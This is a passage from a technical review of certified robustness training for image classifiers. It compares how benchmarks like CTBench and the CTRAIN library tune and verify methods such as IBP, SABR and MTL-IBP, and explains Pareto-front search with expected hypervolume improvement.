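The verifier made the largest visible difference. The IBP and CROWN-IBP papers certified their networks with fast interval bounds, while Müller and colleagues used the complete verifier MN-BaB. In an appendix, they ran MN-BaB on the published CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and its certified accuracy rose from the reported 54.0% to 58.2%. The comparison is approximate because the published network did not quite match the one in the CROWN-IBP paper. SABR's lead in certified accuracy fell from 8.9 points to 4.4. At 8/255 the lead disappeared,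 with IBP certifying 35.30% and SABR 35.25%, although SABR was still three points ahead on natural accuracy.

The same appendix shows that a better verifier could not have closed the gap at 2/255. The CROWN-IBP network's adversarial accuracy, which is an upper bound on the accuracy any verifier could certify, was 59.6%, while SABR's certified accuracy was 62.6%. The SABR network was therefore better than the CROWN-IBP network, but the gap was about half as large as the main table suggested.

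The choice between two strong complete verifiers matters much less. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the verifier that De Palma and colleagues had used with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. Out of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two verifiers gave different results on 15 at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255.

Training conditions also varied. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Müller and colleagues trained for 180 epochs and De Palma and colleagues for 260. On Tiny ImageNet, the SABR networks were trained on images cropped to 56 × 56 pixels, yet the table lists their results beside those of Shi and colleagues, who had not cropped that way. Some of the results that De Palma and colleagues quoted for rival methods came from networks twice as wide as their own, which if anything favoured the rivals. According to Mao and colleagues, published figures were also usually the best of three runs with different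 random seeds.

Papers also differ in how they tune their methods and how much of the tuning they disclose. De Palma and colleagues report that they first found the right order of magnitude for α and for the weight of the L1 penalty, then refined each value by hand. Müller and colleagues list the τ and L1 weight they used in each test but not how they chose them. Kaulen and colleagues found that most papers disclose neither the tuning procedure nor the quantity it was meant to maximise. The two exceptions they name are CTBench, which maximised certified accuracy alone, and De Palma and colleagues, who maximised the sum of natural and certified accuracy.

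The clearest use of the sum is in the validation study from the previous section. De Palma and colleagues chose coefficients by adding the natural loss to an estimate of the worst-case loss, then compared the finished networks by adding natural and certified accuracy. At 8/255, SABR with τ = 0.4 reached 57.23% natural and 33.47% certified accuracy. With τ = 0.7, the value in the original SABR paper, it reached 51.95% and 35.01%. The first network is 3.7 points better on the sum, but the second is 1.5 points better on certified accuracy, so the choice of which to report depends on the objective. A reader who sees only one of these pairs, with no stated objective, can't tell whether a competing method with a different pair is better or was tuned for a different objective.

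### A ranking that flips with the weights

The same thing can happen between two methods that one team has tuned and tested under equal conditions. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 141.26 |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 141.47 |

By certified accuracy STAPS wins, and by the sum SABR wins. To see where the order changes, give natural accuracy a weight w between 0 and 1 and certified accuracy the rest:

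score = w · natural + (1 − w) · certified.

SABR is ahead by 0.81 points on natural accuracy and STAPS by 0.60 points on certified accuracy. The scores are equal when

0.81 · w = 0.60 · (1 − w), so w = 0.60 / 1.41 ≈ 0.43.

STAPS ranks first when w, the weight on natural accuracy, is below 0.43, and SABR ranks first when it is above. Ranking by certified accuracy sets w = 0, and ranking by the plain sum sets w = 0.5. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either weight. The choice depends on how often the user expects someone to tamper with the inputs, and on how much the user values a proof compared with a correct answer on an ordinary image.

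Neither network dominates the other. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one, in which case it ranks higher for every weight strictly between 0 and 1. Single configurations can therefore settle some comparisons. For example, the MTL-IBP network from the same benchmark, with 78.82% natural and 64.41% certified accuracy, dominates both STAPS and SABR.

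One configuration per method is enough to compare two trained networks, but researchers usually want to compare the methods. In their original publications, STAPS had 79.76% natural and 62.98% certified accuracy on this test, and SABR had 79.24% and 62.84%, so the STAPS network dominated. After Mao and colleagues retuned both, neither network dominated the other. The methods were the same, but the configurations chosen to represent them and the training code had changed.

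The ranking is also unreliable for users who know how much weight they give each accuracy. Suppose a user cares equally about both. In the table, the sum of natural and certified accuracy is 0.21 higher for SABR than for STAPS, but both networks were tuned for certified accuracy alone. Tuning for the sum might improve STAPS more than SABR, or less. To find out, someone has to tune each method for the balance the user wants, and since users want different balances, each method has to be tuned many times.

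### Undertuning

The reversal above would occur even with perfect tuning. Undertuning is a separate problem, in which a paper reports a method with hyperparameters that give lower natural and certified accuracy than those a fuller search would have found. The reported configuration is then the worse choice however a user weighs the two accuracies.

A small experiment by Mao and colleagues contains both cases. They trained IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with four weights for the L1 penalty.

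| L1 weight | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.81% | 55.45% |
| 0.000001 | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| 0.000002 | 66.15% | 55.01% |
| 0.000005 | 65.41% | 54.11% |

Choosing between the first two rows is a matter of preference, as one is better on natural accuracy and the other on certified accuracy. The last two rows are undertuned, since the first two dominate them. A paper that used IBP as a baseline with the last setting would make it look about two points worse on both measures than it needs to be. (The gap of half a point between the first two rows may be chance, because IBP's results on this test vary by about 0.7 points between random seeds.)

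To show that a configuration is undertuned, it is enough to find another configuration of the same method that dominates it. Failing to find one doesn't rule out undertuning, because the search may have been too small.

Comparing one configuration per method also tends to favour new methods. Researchers usually put their effort into tuning their own method and quote existing results for older ones. Kaulen and colleagues describe the usual goal of manual tuning as finding a single configuration that compares favourably with the current best. Researchers with that goal have little reason to keep tuning once their method is ahead, and no reason to improve the older ones.

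The largest example in these papers is SABR on Tiny ImageNet, for which Müller and colleagues had published 28.85% natural and 20.46% certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues first compared their new losses with published results such as these, and one of the losses, MTL-IBP, was ahead by 8.7 and 5.6 points, at 37.56% and 26.09%. They then tuned SABR themselves. Lowering τ from 0.4 to 0.01 and making the L1 penalty fifty times heavier raised its accuracies to 38.68% and 25.85%. This cut MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy to 0.24 points and put SABR more than a point ahead on natural accuracy. Almost all of MTL-IBP's apparent advantage over SABR had come from the settings, and De Palma and colleagues attributed the earlier figures to "insufficient tuning and inadequate regularization".

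### What CTBench changed

Mao and colleagues built CTBench to remove these differences. They implemented IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP in one code base, along with two adversarial methods for reference, PGD training and the stronger EDAC. All the certified methods use the CNN7 network, Shi and colleagues' initialisation and regulariser, and the same schedule within each test. For verification, they use IBP and CROWN-IBP on the easy images and MN-BaB, with its 1,000-second limit, on the rest.

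Bringing the methods together exposed two faults in how earlier code computed the averages for batch normalisation. One affected batches of images too large for memory, which have to go through the network in parts. Some programs computed separate averages for each part, so the averages came from fewer images and were noisier. CTBench computes them over the whole batch.

The other fault was that, within a single step, the attack and the robust loss typically used long-run averages, while the natural loss used the averages of the current images. In effect the two losses belonged to two slightly different networks, which made it impossible to train on a mixture of the losses. CTBench sets the averages once per step and uses them for the attack and both losses. Mao and colleagues remark that researchers could discover such faults only by reading the implementations closely, which most have no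 time to do.

The second repair added a setting that let every method give some weight to the natural loss, much as κ does in IBP. The search tried weights from 0 to 0.3. Surprisingly, at small radii a weight above 0 could greatly improve both natural and certified accuracy. The best SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 used a weight of 0.3.

They tuned by grid search, training with combinations of values from fixed lists. Each test used six L1 weights and three values of α, and some also used several training radii. The published hyperparameters often led to overfitting, so they adjusted the L1 weight until accuracy on the training images roughly matched accuracy on held-out ones. For methods such as MTL-IBP, they also averaged the network's weights over several points in training. Kaulen and colleagues say the grid search required up to 250 evaluations.

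Six certified methods in five tests (the four from the first section plus MNIST at ε = 0.1) give 30 pairs of natural and certified accuracy to compare with the published ones. Certified accuracy rose in 26 of them, but natural accuracy rose in only 16. Both rose in 14 cases, so there the new configuration dominates the published one. In another 14, one accuracy rose and the other fell, which moved the method to a different balance between the two. Certified accuracy was the one that rose in 12 of these. In the remaining two cases, the published configuration was better on both.

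The lead of recent methods over IBP shrank at large radii. On MNIST at 0.3, the best published certified accuracy was 93.62%, against 93.10% for IBP. Mao and colleagues express this through the share of images without a certificate:

(100 − 93.10) / (100 − 93.62) − 1 = 8.15%.

IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified than the best method. In CTBench, IBP certifies 93.80% of images and the best method, TAPS, certifies 93.95%, so IBP leaves only 2.48% more uncertified. The best method's lead over IBP fell from 52 images to 15 out of 10,000. All six methods certify the same 9,180 images and none certifies another 452, so the ranking on this test depends on the remaining 368.

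At small radii, the newer methods kept most of their lead over the IBP baseline even after it was better tuned. The best method's advantage fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and from 8.2 to 7.9 points on Tiny ImageNet.

Mao and colleagues say that the improvements from tuning and from the repaired code cannot be separated in general, because the repairs made new settings possible. They give a rough split for IBP on MNIST at 0.3. The published settings, which had produced 93.10%, gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so tuning accounted for about 0.62 of the 0.70 percentage points gained.

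The code had a much larger effect in a second check, which involved training a smaller, five-layer network with settings tuned for CNN7, once in CTBench and once in De Palma and colleagues' code. Certified accuracy was 92.88% in CTBench and 81.81% in the older code for IBP, 92.62% and 90.87% for SABR, and 92.49% and 91.45% for MTL-IBP. IBP therefore ranks first and MTL-IBP last in CTBench, while the order is reversed in the older code. The differences within CTBench are too small to support much of a conclusion, but the eleven-point change for IBP means that software alone can lower a baseline's rank.

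Mao and colleagues also found that certified training left fewer unstable neurons than adversarial training did, which makes both attacks and proofs easier. At small radii, the methods with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, but this pattern was much weaker at large radii. They also tested the MNIST networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and altered brightness. Certified training often did better than ordinary training, but the methods' ranking by certified accuracy had little to do with their ranking on corrupted images. So even a correct ranking by certified accuracy would not hold for every kind of robustness.

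### Gaps in the grid

CTBench's tuning was uneven. For SABR, the search mostly kept τ at its published value and raised it when the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy was large. On Tiny ImageNet, τ therefore stayed at 0.4, although De Palma and colleagues had already got far better results with 0.01. CTBench lists SABR there at 30.58% natural and 20.96% certified accuracy, about eight and five points below the network De Palma and colleagues retuned. MTL-IBP leads SABR by 6.8 points of certified accuracy in CTBench's table. Against the retuned network, it would lead by only 1.9 points and would trail by 2.7 points on natural accuracy. Differences in code and verifiers could hardly explain a change of that size.

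The values of α for MTL-IBP raise a similar doubt. The grid contained 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for both CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny ImageNet. The smallest value worked best on CIFAR-10 and the largest on Tiny ImageNet, so in each case a better value may lie just outside the grid. The published configuration for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 used α = 0.004, which was not in the grid, and its network had 1.3 points more natural accuracy than CTBench's.

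Despite these limits, CTBench is far more systematic than the earlier practice of copying figures between papers. But a hand-made grid reflects its designers' beliefs about which values are promising, and those beliefs come from the same literature that the benchmark was meant to correct.

### The cost of maximising certified accuracy

Mao and colleagues state openly that they aimed for the highest certified accuracy, and they note that earlier work did the same. This aim has some merit because it gives every method the same target and takes some account of natural accuracy, which certified accuracy can never exceed.

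They also published curves for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, showing how natural and certified accuracy change with τ or α. As the parameter decreases from a high value, both accuracies improve at first, but then certified accuracy falls steeply while natural accuracy keeps rising.

On the first stretch of these curves, a lower value improves both natural and certified accuracy. Once certified accuracy peaks, every further gain in natural accuracy comes with a loss of certified accuracy. Maximising certified accuracy selects this peak, which has the lowest natural accuracy of all the configurations that someone could reasonably prefer. The main table of CTBench compares every method at this extreme, or as near to it as the grid allowed.

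Kaulen and colleagues object that the benchmark's results often favoured certified accuracy, which in some tests markedly lowered natural accuracy. The results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 support their objection. The last column gives the change in the sum of the two accuracies, in points.

| Method | Natural, published | Natural, CTBench | Certified, published | Certified, CTBench | Change in sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
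| IBP | 66.84% | 67.49% | 52.85% | 55.99% | +3.79 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 67.60% | 53.97% | 57.11% | −0.78 |
| SABR | 79.24% | 77.86% | 62.84% | 63.61% | −0.61 |
| TAPS | 75.09% | 74.44% | 61.56% | 61.27% | −0.94 |
| STAPS | 79.76% | 77.05% | 62.98% | 64.21% | −1.48 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 78.82% | 63.24% | 64.41% | −0.12 |

Five of the six methods improved in certified accuracy, but five of the six got worse in the sum of natural and certified accuracy. STAPS, for example, gained 1.2 points of certified accuracy but lost 2.7 points of natural accuracy. The published figures are the best of three runs, which favors them, so the smallest of these losses may not be real, but the general direction is clear.

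Some of the lost natural accuracy brought no gain in certified accuracy. With a broader search, Kaulen and colleagues found an MTL-IBP configuration for this test with 79.87% natural and 64.54% certified accuracy. Its natural accuracy is a full point higher than in CTBench, and its certified accuracy is at least as high. The CTBench configuration was therefore slightly undertuned as well as tuned for one particular preference, and readers can't tell from a table with one row per method how much of the loss came from each.

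## Finding each method's Pareto front by multi-objective search

A fair comparison needs the full range of good trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy that each method can reach. Kaulen and colleagues search for these trade-offs automatically. Their search keeps every configuration unless another is better on one accuracy and at least as good on the other. The user then chooses among the remaining configurations.

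### Dominance, fronts and hypervolume

In symbols, configuration a, with natural accuracy n(a) and certified accuracy c(a), dominates configuration b if

n(a) ≥ n(b) and c(a) ≥ c(b), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

The Pareto set contains the configurations that no other configuration dominates, and the Pareto front contains their accuracy pairs. The true front depends on every configuration that the settings allow, but there are too many to train them all. In practice, "front" means the undominated pairs among the networks trained so far, so another trial can add a point and remove others.

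Three SABR networks from the front that Kaulen and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 will serve as an example.

| Network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.10% | 60.03% |
| B | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| C | 79.90% | 64.49% |

None of them dominates another, because each row has higher certified accuracy and lower natural accuracy than the one before. On the weighted score from the previous section, A scores highest if the weight w on natural accuracy is above 0.78, C if it is below 0.16, and B in between.

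Running an ordinary search many times with different weights can find several points on the front, but it would miss others. Suppose B had certified only 61.0% of the images. Neither A nor C would dominate it, and it would be the only one of the three to meet a requirement of at least 80% natural and 61% certified accuracy. Yet no weight would select it, because on a plot of the two accuracies it would lie below the straight line from A to C. Weights also require the user to fix the trade-off in advance, which most people find difficult, according to Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2020) in *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*.

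A search without weights still needs some number that rises as the front improves. The usual one is the hypervolume, which for two accuracies is simply an area. Choose a reference point r that is worse than every network of interest. Each point p on the front then dominates a rectangle with r and p at opposite corners, and

HV(P, r) = area of the union of these rectangles over all p in the front P.

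With r = (0, 0) and accuracies written as fractions, one can cut the area under A, B and C into three horizontal strips:

- 0.8310 × 0.6003 = 0.4988 for the rectangle under A;
- 0.8196 × (0.6411 − 0.6003) = 0.0334 for the strip that B adds above it;
- 0.7990 × (0.6449 − 0.6411) = 0.0030 for the strip that C adds on top.

The total is about 0.535. Adding C to a front that already has A and B raises the hypervolume by only 0.003.

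B contributes even less. Removing only B lowers the hypervolume by 0.0206 × 0.0408, or 0.0008. But B is the best of the three for every weight between 0.16 and 0.78, a range that probably covers most users. A and C contribute more area because they are at the ends of the front, where each alone covers a long, thin strip extending to an axis. A network's contribution to hypervolume is therefore a poor measure of how much it matters to users.

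The length of those strips depends on the reference point. With r = (0.60, 0.40), the total falls to 0.056 and C's contribution falls to just under 0.0008, slightly less than B's, which does not change. Moving the reference point can even reverse a ranking. C alone covers more than A alone when measured from (0, 0), at 0.515 against 0.499, but less when measured from (0.70, 0.40), at 0.0242 against 0.0262.

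If one front dominates another everywhere, its hypervolume is larger from any reference point below both, but a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance. When two fronts cross, the one with the larger hypervolume can still be the worse choice for someone who needs high natural accuracy, and hypervolume alone does not show where they cross. Kaulen and colleagues compare methods by the fronts themselves and use hypervolume only to steer the search and track its progress.

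### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next network to train

Each trial requires training a network from scratch, for at least 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, and then testing it. SABR has 14 settings in this search, so even a very coarse grid with two values per setting would need 16,384 networks.

Bayesian optimisation uses extra computation between trials to reduce the number of trials needed. It fits a statistical model that needs little compute, called a surrogate, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the accuracy of configurations that haven't been trained yet, with an uncertainty for each prediction. An acquisition function then uses these predictions to score how useful each trial would be. The search trains the highest-scoring configuration, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate.

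The surrogate here is a Gaussian process, which rests on the assumption that similar configurations give similar results. Take a single setting that runs from 0 to 1, and suppose that before any trial the model predicts a score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. The correlation between the scores of two settings a distance d apart is

ρ = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the similarity fades. Now someone trains one network, at 0.5, and it scores y = 1. Elsewhere the prediction becomes ρ · y, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). For ℓ = 0.2, the prediction at 0.6 is 0.88, give or take 0.47. At 0.9 it is 0.14, give or take 0.99, so the trial has taught the model almost nothing about that end of the range.

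With many settings and trials, the calculation requires matrix algebra but behaves the same way. Kaulen and colleagues use this correlation formula, rescale every setting to the range 0 to 1, and fit the length scales to the data. They model natural and certified accuracy with separate Gaussian processes.

Their acquisition function is expected hypervolume improvement (EHVI). The hypervolume improvement of a new point is the area it would add to the current front:

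HVI(p) = HV(P ∪ {p}, r) − HV(P, r).

Before the trial nobody knows p, so EHVI averages the improvement over all the outcomes that the surrogates allow, weighted by their probability. Suppose the current front is A, B and C, with the reference point at (0, 0), and there are two candidates. The first will certainly reach 82.5% natural and 63.0% certified accuracy. It fits into the gap between A and B and adds 0.0054 × 0.0297, or 0.00016. The second has one chance in ten of reaching 84.0% and 64.0%, which would add 0.0062, and otherwise produces a dominated network that adds nothing. Its expected improvement is 0.0006, almost four times as large, so the search tries the second. This is how EHVI balances unexplored regions against small, safe refinements. (Real surrogates predict bell curves rather than two outcomes, but the averaging works the same way.)

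A search that only maximizes area could use many trials on networks that hardly anyone would want, such as the almost uncertifiable ones that SABR and MTL-IBP produce as τ or α approaches zero. Kaulen and colleagues therefore set a minimum for each accuracy and call a configuration feasible if it meets both. Daulton and colleagues show how to build such constraints into EHVI by multiplying the improvement by 1 if the outcome is feasible and by 0 if not. The average improvement is then lower for configurations that will probably miss a minimum.

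Daulton and colleagues also found a way to compute exact gradients of EHVI, which show how it responds to a small change in each setting. In their tests, this made the search for the best next candidate about ten times faster. Their method outperformed every other method they tried, including quasi-random sampling, on four test problems with between 2 and 12 settings, among them the design of a car frame and the control of video streaming. Certified training has slightly more settings than any of these. EHVI also treats each observed result as exact, but the accuracy of a trained network varies with the random seed, so a configuration can reach the front and stay there because of one lucky run.

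### The algorithm line by line

Kaulen and colleagues give their procedure as Algorithm 1. Its inputs (line 1) are the trial budget b, the number r of initial random trials, the training method T, the incomplete verifier v, the data set D, and the two minimum accuracies.

- Line 2 draws r configurations at random from the search space.
- Line 3 trains a network with each of them and measures its natural accuracy and a cheap proxy for its certified accuracy. Each configuration goes into a record, ζ, together with its two accuracies.
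- Line 4 extracts the current Pareto set P, which contains the configurations in ζ that meet both minimum accuracies and that nothing else in ζ dominates.
- Line 5 opens a loop that repeats lines 6 to 9 until the budget runs out.
- Line 6 fits four surrogates to the record, one for each accuracy and one for each constraint.
- Line 7 looks for the configuration with the highest EHVI, given the surrogates, the current set P and the two minimum accuracies.
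- Line 8 trains and measures that configuration and adds it to ζ.
- Line 9 recomputes P, because the new network may dominate old members.
- Line 10 closes the loop, and line 11 returns P.

Any network that dominates a feasible network has accuracies at least as high, so it meets the same minimums. Line 4 therefore does not need to check whether the dominating network is feasible.

Only lines 3 and 8 take much computation. Line 7 trains no models, so it can consider many candidates. It uses Optuna, a general hyperparameter search package, which passes the calculation to another package, BoTorch. In Optuna 2.10, an older release, this step samples 1,024 candidates, starts 20 gradient searches from among them, and estimates each EHVI from 256 simulated outcomes.

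The same release of Optuna also sets the reference point, which Daulton and colleagues leave to the user's judgement. It places the point just below the worst value seen so far for each accuracy, including values from infeasible networks, so one failed training run can lower the point. As the example with A, B and C showed, a low reference point favours the ends of the front, so the search would then focus more on the ends, as far as the minimum accuracies allow.

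### Budget and search space

Each run has 100 trials. The first 10 are random, and EHVI chooses the other 90. Kaulen and colleagues repeat the run with three random seeds, because a single run might get stuck in one region or explore one part of the front too thoroughly. They then merge the three fronts and discard any dominated points. This makes 300 networks per method and test, somewhat more than the maximum of 250 evaluations that Mao and colleagues needed for their grid search. The main comparison covers four methods on three tests, for a total of 3,600 trained networks.

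The minimum accuracies differ by test:

| Test | Minimum natural accuracy | Minimum certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 60% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 40% | 25% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 20% | 15% |

The search space consists of ten settings that all methods share and a few that belong to particular methods.

| Setting | Methods | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up epochs | all | 0 to 5 |
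| Ramp-up epochs | all | 10 to 75% of all epochs |
| Learning rate (size of the weight updates) | all | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| Factor that later reduces the learning rate | all | 0.00001 to 0.9 |
| First reduction, counted from the end of ramp-up | all | 0 to 50% of all epochs |
| Second reduction, counted from the first | all | 0 to 25% of all epochs |
| L1 weight | all | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Weight of Shi and colleagues' regulariser | all | 0 to 1 |
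| Training radius as a multiple of the test radius | all | 1 to 2 |
| Optimiser (rule for updating the weights) | all | Adam, AdamW or RAdam |
| κ at the start of ramp-up | IBP, CROWN-IBP | 0 to 1 |
| Final κ as a fraction of the starting κ | IBP, CROWN-IBP | 0 to 1 |
| β at the end of ramp-up (it starts at 1) | CROWN-IBP | 0 to 1 |
| τ | SABR | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| α | MTL-IBP | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| PGD steps | SABR, MTL-IBP | 1 to 10 |
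| PGD step size | SABR, MTL-IBP | 0.1 to 2 |
| Scaling factor for the attack radius | SABR, MTL-IBP | 1 to 3 |

IBP thus has 12 settings to tune, CROWN-IBP 13, and SABR and MTL-IBP 14 each.

Some of these settings depend on others. Network B above, for example, had 3 warm-up epochs and 104 ramp-up epochs, with the first learning-rate reduction set for 27 epochs after ramp-up and the second for 13 epochs after the first. Its learning rate dropped at epochs 134 and 147, out of 160. The program ignores any reduction that would fall after the end of training. The final κ is set as a fraction of the starting κ, so κ never rises during ramp-up. In the published configurations, one IBP network has a starting κ of 0.262 and an "end κ" of 0.677. The second number must be the fraction, which puts the final κ at about 0.18.

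Kaulen and colleagues tried to include every plausible value, whether or not earlier papers had found it useful. They brought back the gradual changes in κ and β that Shi and colleagues had dropped. They also allowed five warm-up epochs and three optimisers, where related work had used at most one warm-up epoch and only Adam. The search could still find the simpler recipes if they were better, since setting κ = 0 and β = 1 throughout would reproduce the losses used by Shi and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues.

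The search did not tune the batch size, which was fixed at 512 images instead of the usual 128 (or 256 on MNIST). For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this means 98 weight updates per epoch instead of 391, or about 15,700 instead of 62,600 over 160 epochs. Larger batches tend to hurt certified training, so comparisons with published results are probably somewhat conservative. It is unknown whether the larger batch size hurts all four methods equally.

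### The CTRAIN library

The search is part of *CTRAIN*, an open-source library for certified training from RWTH Aachen University that reached version 1.0.0 in October 2026. The library covers the four methods of the main comparison as well as TAPS, STAPS, CC-IBP, Exp-IBP and a newer method, CC-Dist. The user puts a network into a wrapper for the chosen method, and all wrappers share the same commands for training, attacks, and incomplete and complete verification.

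The `hpo` command runs the search. The example in the library's description uses the study's settings for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 100 trials, batches of 512, minimum accuracies of 0.60 and 0.40, and the BoTorch sampler. However, it measures accuracy on held-out training images, whereas the main study tuned on the test images. The command returns every Pareto-optimal trial with its saved network. Each call covers one seed, so the full protocol requires three calls, whose results are then merged. For a quick run on a small budget, the CTRAIN tutorial replaces BoTorch with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm. Daulton and colleagues describe such algorithms as robust but say they need many more evaluations.

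An earlier version of CTRAIN had a command of the same name that ran another optimiser, SMAC3, for five days by default and returned one best configuration. In the code of CTRAIN's *SABRModelWrapper*, the best configuration was the one with the highest sum of natural, adversarial and certified accuracy, weighted equally. Two of those three terms measure robustness, so the sum favoured robustness in a way that a user could easily overlook. The new command does not use these weights.

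Software can shift results by several points, as the IBP baseline in the previous section showed, so Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in CTRAIN. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP reached 67.35% natural and 53.21% certified accuracy, compared with the published 66.84% and 52.85%. MTL-IBP reached 80.04% and 50.09% with incomplete verification, compared with 80.11% and 51.35%. Kaulen and colleagues call the differences negligible, which is a little generous at 8/255, where MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 2.3 points below the published figure and its natural accuracy 1.0 point above. The checks for SABR and CROWN-IBP are less informative, because the published SABR figures came from a stronger verifier and the published CROWN-IBP figures from a different network and schedule. Still, none of these comparisons suggests that CTRAIN overstates networks' accuracy.

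Kaulen has published 145 networks from the final fronts in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, with a file listing each one's accuracies, so anyone can check the results without repeating the training.

### How the fronts grow with the number of trials

Kaulen and colleagues recorded the hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), after different numbers of trials per seed. The figures after 10 trials come from random sampling alone.

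| Test | Method | 10 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials | Gain from 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 0.360 | 0.397 | 0.399 | 0.6% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 0.398 | 0.440 | 0.457 | 4.0% |
| | SABR | 0.428 | 0.471 | 0.475 | 1.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 0.448 | 0.475 | 0.482 | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 0.183 | 0.211 | 0.213 | 1.2% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 0.143 | 0.196 | 0.207 | 5.8% |
| | SABR | 0.137 | 0.189 | 0.194 | 2.7% |
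| | MTL-IBP | 0.152 | 0.199 | 0.203 | 1.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.6% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 3.5% |
| | SABR | 0.085 | 0.103 | 0.112 | 9.1% |
| | MTL-IBP | 0.103 | 0.113 | 0.114 | 1.0% |

These numbers must come from the proxy rather than from complete verification, because the table gives SABR 0.475 at 2/255, while A, B and C alone cover 0.535 when computed from their final certified accuracies. The table therefore shows the progress of the search and does not rank the finished networks.

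Most of the growth comes early, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that 50 trials per seed usually give a good approximation. In some cases, though, stopping early would distort the comparison between methods. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's hypervolume is 21% larger than SABR's after 10 trials but only 1% larger after 100. At 8/255, MTL-IBP is ahead of CROWN-IBP after 50 trials but behind it after 100. SABR's hypervolume on Tiny ImageNet still grew by 2% over the last 25 trials, so its front may be unfinished.

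It is unclear how much of the fronts' growth is due to Bayesian optimisation, because further random trials would have enlarged them too. Kaulen and colleagues compare their search with one that varies only α, but they do not report a random search with the same budget. This evidence does not fully support their statement that only state-of-the-art Bayesian methods could find such configurations.

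### What the protocol equalises and what it leaves to judgement

The protocol removes the most obvious sources of favouritism. Old and new methods get the same number of trials, the same network and the same ranges for shared settings. No run starts from a published configuration, so no method benefits from years of earlier manual tuning.

However, giving each method the same number of trials does not give it the same compute. At 2/255, the search took 96 hours for IBP, 227 for SABR, 237 for MTL-IBP and 318 for CROWN-IBP. IBP could have tried more than three times as many configurations in the time CROWN-IBP took, but it would probably have gained little from them, given its growth of only 0.6% over the last 50 trials. The equal trial count also isn't adjusted for the number of settings, and SABR and MTL-IBP have two more to explore than IBP.

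The search ranges are a larger source of doubt. They leave out some values chosen in earlier work, although Kaulen and colleagues write that they cover them all. The original SABR paper used τ = 0.7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the search stops at 0.5. On that test, the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy on the front has τ = 0.5, the limit of the range. Mao and colleagues trained their best SABR network at 2/255 with a weight of 0.3 on the natural loss, and the search has no such setting for SABR.

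Other networks on the fronts also have settings at the edges of the search ranges. On Tiny ImageNet, both MTL-IBP networks whose settings the paper lists have α = 0.001, the smallest value allowed, and two of the three SABR networks have τ = 0.001. At 8/255, one MTL-IBP network has α = 0.5, the largest value allowed. Several MTL-IBP networks used all five warm-up epochs. The best values in Mao and colleagues' grid were also at its edge. The ranges here are far wider, but better configurations may still lie just outside them.

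Choosing the minimum accuracies also takes judgement, and they apply to the proxy, the only certified accuracy available during the search. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR's published configuration for 2/255, CROWN certified 46.29% of the images, only six points above the 40% minimum. The original paper had reported 62.84% with a complete verifier. A configuration with slightly looser bounds would count as infeasible and be excluded from the front, even if a complete verifier could certify far more than 40%.

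## Measuring certified accuracy at an affordable cost

Complete verification is too slow to run on every network that the search trains. For the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues verified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, α,β-CROWN took an average of 47 seconds per test image, or about 132 hours per network for all 10,000 images. At that rate, verifying all 300 trials for this one method and test would take about four and a half years on a single graphics processor.

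They therefore measure every trial's certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers, then check a selection of the networks on the resulting front with α,β-CROWN.

### Cheap proofs first

IBP is run on every image first. CROWN-IBP then runs only on the images IBP failed to certify, and CROWN runs only on those that remain. The proxy objective is the share of images certified by any of the three methods. Each method's proof is valid on its own, so one is enough to certify an image, and the proxy can never exceed the share of images on which the network is truly robust.

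*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma et al., 2026) shows that such a sequence can save time and certify more inputs. On one MNIST network, a slow verifier alone took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the inputs. Running a faster, looser verifier first cut the total time to 72 minutes and raised the certified share to 36%, partly because the slow verifier often failed to converge.

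The sequence also gives a fairer measure of networks trained with IBP. CROWN is not always the tighter verifier on these networks, so a proxy based on CROWN alone could underestimate their certified accuracy.

In the second stage, α,β-CROWN runs for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues used its standard configuration because tuned settings might have favoured one training method, although tuning a verifier is known to matter. The α,β-CROWN results then replace the proxy values, and any network now dominated by another drops off the front.

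### Dropping near-duplicates

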